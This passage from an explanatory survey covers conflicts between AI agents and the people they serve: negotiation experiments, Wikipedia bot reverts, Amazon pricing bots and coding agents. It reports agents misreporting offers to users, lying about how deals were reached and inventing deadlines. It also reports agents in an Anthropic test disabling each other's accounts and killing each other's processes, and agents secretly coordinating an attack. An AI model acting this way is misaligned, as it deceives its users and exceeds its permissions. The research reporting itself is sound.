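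When a side had a user, its average payoff rose by 13.7%. The largest gains were 35.8% in a sale of one item and 25.9% in the division of $100. In those games, a side can raise its average by taking more of the surplus or by reaching agreement more often, but only the second makes bargaining more efficient. Having a user made no reliable difference to the payoff in the two games where both sides could gain by trading different items.

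Further runs with four of the models show which parts of the consultation mattered. The gains were larger than in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with each other. "Misconduct towards user" means false reports, claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, and invented urgency.

| Role of the user | Change in payoff | Misconduct towards user |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs, answers and approves | +24.0% | 13.4% of runs |
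| Instructs at the start, then leaves everything to the agent | +18.6% | 9.7% |
| Leaves everything to the agent throughout | +0.9% | 8.5% |
| Instructs and answers, but doesn't approve the deal | +22.5% | 4.3% |
| Full role, and can read the agents' conversation | +22.2% | 13.9% |
| Full role, and the agent also sees the payoffs | +24.2% | 15.8% |

The approval step added little to the payoff. Telling the agent the exact payoffs, in addition to letting it talk to a user, also made little difference, so the agent seems to have learned what it needed from the conversation. This is encouraging, but five of the seven games involve bargaining over a single number, such as a price, and an agent needs to know little more than whether its user wants that number higher or lower. Bargaining over a list of holiday plans or contract terms would be a harder test.

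The gain probably came from users' advice on how to bargain. Agents with users made more demanding opening offers on average, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without users. The gain can't have come from correcting a misunderstanding, because agents without users already had the right payoffs in their prompts.

### A deal that both sides approved too soon

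A user's approval can prevent a deal that is worse than no deal, but it doesn't reliably reveal that a better deal is available. Pan and colleagues publish one complete negotiation in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The first camper values a package of food at 4, water at 3 and firewood at 5. The second values them at 3, 4 and 5.

The second camper's agent proposed the following split, and the first camper approved it:

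| | Food | Water | Firewood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First camper** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| **Second camper** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The agreed split is inefficient because each camper would gain 1 point, for totals of 22 and 17, if the first swapped its water for the second's food. The first camper had told its agent at the start that water was the best item to concede. But when the offer arrived, the camper compared the 21 points with the 5 it would get without a deal and approved.

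A user in this position can't easily see the better deal, because it depends on the other side's preferences. The agent would have to raise the possibility, for example by asking whether the user would give up the water for more food.

### When an agent misreports an offer

Approval also fails if the agent misrepresents what the user is approving. In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, agents misreported facts to their own users in about 13% of negotiations. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model identified these cases, and its judgements agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels in a sample of 20 negotiations.

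In one game, two players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The other player offered the user both hats and proposed to keep the rest. The user's agent wrongly reported that the user would also get the ball, and the user told it to accept. While accepting, the agent noted in its private reasoning that it had made a mistake. But when it asked for final approval, it told the user that "the system" was asking to confirm a different allocation from the one the agent had negotiated.

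The software attached the exact terms to the approval request, so the user noticed that the ball was missing and refused. The approval step stopped a deal that the user had misunderstood, but it did not correct the misunderstanding, and the user now wanted its agent to carry out an agreement that had never existed. The real offer was worth 6 to the user, the imaginary one was worth 7, and no deal was worth 0. If the user had kept insisting on the imaginary offer, the false report could have left both sides without a deal.

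In another game, a user told its agent to counter a demand for $43 with $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent promised to do so but accepted $43 at once. It then told the user that the other side had "held firm", and the user approved. The agent reported the terms correctly but lied about how it had reached them, so showing the user the exact terms didn't expose the error. The error cost the user at most $1, which the other side gained, so the outcome was not inefficient.

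Other agents put pressure on their users. One said it would finalise a deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Another claimed that a seller had refused to lower the price, but the seller had never said so.

Removing the approval step cut misconduct towards users from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs, probably because agents had one fewer occasion to describe the deal, and so to misreport it. The drop therefore doesn't show that approval is harmful overall. Letting users read the agents' conversation didn't reduce misconduct. Misconduct had almost no correlation with payoffs, so it looks more like an error in handling the conversation than a bargaining tactic.

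Consulting a user also made agents more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed demand. This happened in 17.35% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.92% without one. One user described its target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. Presenting a target this way has the same effect as overstating a seller's floor.

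### Users who overrule a good offer

Real users can also make worse decisions than their agents. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play the chip-trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, again in groups of three and with assigned private values. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

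- An advisor proposed a trade, which the user could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on the user's own proposal before the user sent it.
- A delegate acted for the user without asking for approval.

All three used the same underlying model, and participants could choose on every turn whether to use it. More participants preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%) or the other option, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains.

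The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every version of the game. People using the advisor or the coach often changed or ignored these proposals and went back to the kinds of trades they made without help. The delegate did better because its proposals went out unchanged. They also gave other players better trades to choose from, which raised the gains of players who weren't using the delegate by 21.6%.

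This is consistent with the higher payoffs that Pan and colleagues found with simulated users, because they measured one side's payoff and Zhu and colleagues measured the whole group's gains. A user who tells an agent to demand more can help one side without increasing the total.

The results are also specific to a game in which the agent knew exactly what each chip was worth to its user, so participants who overruled it could not have been correcting a mistaken instruction. Outside the laboratory, the user may know something that the agent doesn't, as the snowboard buyer did. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the agent act on its own but giving the user a short period to veto the result. A veto could have stopped the snowboard purchase without requiring the buyer to approve every offer, but only if he had looked at the deal in time and his agent had described it correctly.

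## Clashes between bots already in use

Outside the laboratory, nobody gives agents a table of payoffs, so a researcher who sees one program undo another's work has to find out why. Wikipedia is an unusually good place to do this because it keeps a public record of edits. Volunteers there run bots, programs that edit from their own accounts to repair links, check spelling or remove vandalism. The volunteer who runs a bot is its principal, and the rules in the bot's code serve as its objective.

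### Counting reverts

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, measured how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. They collected the names of 6,627 suspected bots, checked the accounts' pages, and kept the 1,549 that were bots. To find reverts, they computed a short code from the full text of an article after every edit. If edits 9 and 12 left the same code, edit 12 had restored an earlier version, and they counted it as a revert of whoever made edit 10. The method works in any language but doesn't account for the purpose of the edits.

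On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Bots also edit far more than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so these counts don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. The pattern over time seemed more informative, because reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart and went back and forth, sometimes for years, while reverts between two people mostly went one way.

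Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help could end up in "continuous disagreement", which wasted resources. They thought this likely happened because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They also noted that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. A central database, Wikidata, began to take over those links in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

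### What the reverts were for

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016 and investigated what the bots had been doing. They read individual edits, owners' applications for permission to run their bots, and the discussions that followed. They then sorted the reverts by patterns in the bots' short edit summaries and checked random samples by hand.

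One of their examples concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, an editor renamed it by adding spaces around the dash in the title. An older title still redirected to the previous name, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it at the new one. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, pointed the old title back. The usual measure counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although both bots ran the same code for the same purpose and each did what its owner wanted. Two agents with identical objectives can undo each other's work when circumstances change back.

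Repairs of this kind and work on links between languages made up 95.8% of the bots' reverts of each other in articles. The median delay before a revert was 62 days, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never responded on that article. The earlier finding that bots go back and forth only seems to contradict this, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles. If Xqbot updates DarknessBot's link on one article and DarknessBot updates Xqbot's link on another, the two appear to be retaliating, although neither edit was a response to the other.

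Geiger and Halfaker estimate that real conflict accounts for at most 4% of the reverts in articles, and probably about 0.5%. The higher figure includes every revert they could not classify. The lower figure includes only possible conflicts in which the same two bots clashed more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its revert. These made up 3,007 of the 561,936 reverts.

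These percentages may understate how common conflict was in the years Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. The later data include 2013, when one bot, Addbot, removed 146,614 sets of links that Wikidata had made redundant, with the community's approval. Such clean-ups raise the total and so lower the share of real fights. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that fights became rarer as Wikipedia's rules for bots matured. Both are long-standing Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, but they published their data and code so that others could check the classification.

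### Real fights had different causes

Some bots did conflict, such as Mathbot and FrescoBot, which exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each article's title twice in every link, once as the destination and once as the display text. FrescoBot removed the repetition, and Mathbot's next update restored it. Readers would have seen the same text either way, and the developers had no real disagreement. This case supports the claim that mismatched objectives cause waste, since each bot followed its own rule correctly and the two rules were incompatible. But the waste was small, and nobody noticed it for more than two years.

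In another clash, an administrator gave two bots inconsistent instructions. Wikipedians had decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. The administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name but forgot to change the page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved them back. Better negotiation between the bots' owners beforehand wouldn't have helped, because the administrator made the mistake later, when instructing the bots.

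The most intense conflict came from a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links. In July 2016, it sometimes deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and CyberBot II broke them again. The bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article, even though their developers agreed completely about what the bots should do. Throughout the conflict, CyberBot II's edit summaries described its edits as rescuing sources, so a researcher who trusted the summaries would have mistaken the damage for maintenance.

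In another case, the principals really did disagree. Mathbot's lists linked to redirects and to pages that list several meanings of a term, which helped a group of mathematics editors coordinate their work. Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged such links, and other bots replaced them. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the two groups agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that the mathematics editors would keep separate lists elsewhere. If both groups preferred this arrangement to endless reverts, the fight was inefficient despite their conflicting preferences.

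In all of these cases, the edit history shows one bot undoing another's work, so Geiger and Halfaker could tell the causes apart only because Wikipedia also preserves what owners intended and how they resolved the problem. CyberBot II's developer switched it off, found the bug and restarted it, which is much stronger evidence that the bug caused the damage than a count of reverts would be. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. Conflicts that nobody discussed would have left less evidence, so the researchers may have missed some.

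### A book priced at $23.7 million

The best-known clash between pricing programs involved a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory looked for a copy on Amazon. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) quotes prices starting at $35.54 for used copies, and prices of $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 for two new ones.

Eisen then checked the prices every day and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's, a figure that Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes from Eisen. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

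0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of about 26.8% a day. At that rate, a $35 book would pass $2 million in about 46 days.

According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which allows ten cycles. Over ten cycles, the two rules would multiply bordeebook's first price by about 10.78, bringing it within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the rise, but it doesn't explain why the sellers chose them.

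Each rule was a reasonable proxy for profit against an ordinary competitor. Profnath's rule made its copy slightly cheaper, so customers who wanted the lowest price would choose it. Eisen suggested that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if somebody ordered one, in which case its 27% markup would cover the cost. If a person at profnath had fixed the price at $40, bordeebook would have charged $50.82 and stayed there.

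The rules failed together because neither included an estimate of what customers would pay. Each program multiplied the other's price by a fixed number, rather than searching for the highest possible score like the over-optimised proxies discussed earlier. Under such rules, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers that both used profnath's rule would halve their prices in about 200 days. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, and a minimum would stop the fall.

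The harm was much smaller than the peak price suggests. When a high price prevented a sale, the customer and profnath lost only the surplus they would have shared, whether the price was $1,000 or $23 million. Customers could also buy a used copy. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the spiral ended on 18 April, when profnath noticed the price.

### Coding agents that collide

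Language-model agents now work on shared software projects, which leave records much like Wikipedia's. Each agent usually edits its own copy of the code and then proposes its changes for the shared version. A merge conflict occurs when the version-control software cannot combine two sets of changes automatically, for example because both alter the same lines.

*When Agents Collide* (2026) summarises a study that replayed 716 merges. Changes from the same coding agent conflicted in 19.8% of cases, compared with 41.7% for changes from two different agents. This is partly because agents solve the same problem differently. For example, one may edit a function that another has deleted and replaced. Clashes between an edit and a deletion made up 26.8% of the conflicting passages. The agents also couldn't see each other's unfinished work.

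Two agents with the same instruction can easily rewrite the same function, so a merge conflict does not show that the agents had different goals. The comparison may also reflect differences between projects, because those that use several kinds of agent could be busier. In *When your agents start breaking each other's code*, Welty describes such an overlap in his own product. Two agents working in parallel changed the same file, and one created database locks that crashed the live system. Nothing in his account indicates that their objectives clashed.

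A low rate of merge conflicts doesn't necessarily mean that agents are working together well, either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of up to 80 agents tried to build a computer game. With two of the newer models, most proposed changes were merged, but largely because the agents rarely edited each other's files, and the games were still bad.

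### Conflicting instructions, in a test and in use

The same report includes a direct test of contradictory instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to one program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. One program could not satisfy all three instructions, but the agents could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

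With every model tested, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. Each model played 120 episodes of up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

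We know the conflicting instructions caused the clash because Anthropic wrote them. Misreading probably contributed as much to the escalation as the instructions did, since agents that recognised the others' behaviour as the result of conflicting orders often negotiated a truce and cleaned up the damage. The test doesn't show how often such clashes happen in ordinary use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but it gives no details of that case.

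Agents at Anthropic also exhausted a shared resource without contradictory instructions. They managed jobs on a system with limited capacity, had no other way to coordinate, and flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The AI Village, a long-running public project, is closer to everyday use. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day, mostly towards a common goal. Many of their failures came from faulty memory or from failing to stop when they should have. In one game with secret saboteurs, an agent running on DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out, though the rules of the game encouraged such suspicion.

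The most prominent recent incidents involved unwanted cooperation between agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face when they should have been working separately. That attack is not evidence about clashing objectives.

There appears to be no detailed first-hand account from 2025 or 2026 of AI agents in ordinary use wasting their principals' resources because those principals had given them conflicting instructions. More generally, *Agents of Chaos* notes "limited empirical grounding" on which failures emerge when agents operate continuously among people and other agents.

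This doesn't show that such clashes are rare. A company has little reason to publish its agents' mistakes, and a failed negotiation leaves fewer traces than a reverted edit. If a buyer's agent walks away, the log may contain its last offer but not the price its principal would have paid. Even Project Deal, which recorded every sale among Anthropic's employees, did not measure the sales that its agents missed. An investigator would need both sets of instructions and both principals' real limits to establish why two companies' agents failed to agree, and rival negotiators try to keep that information from each other.
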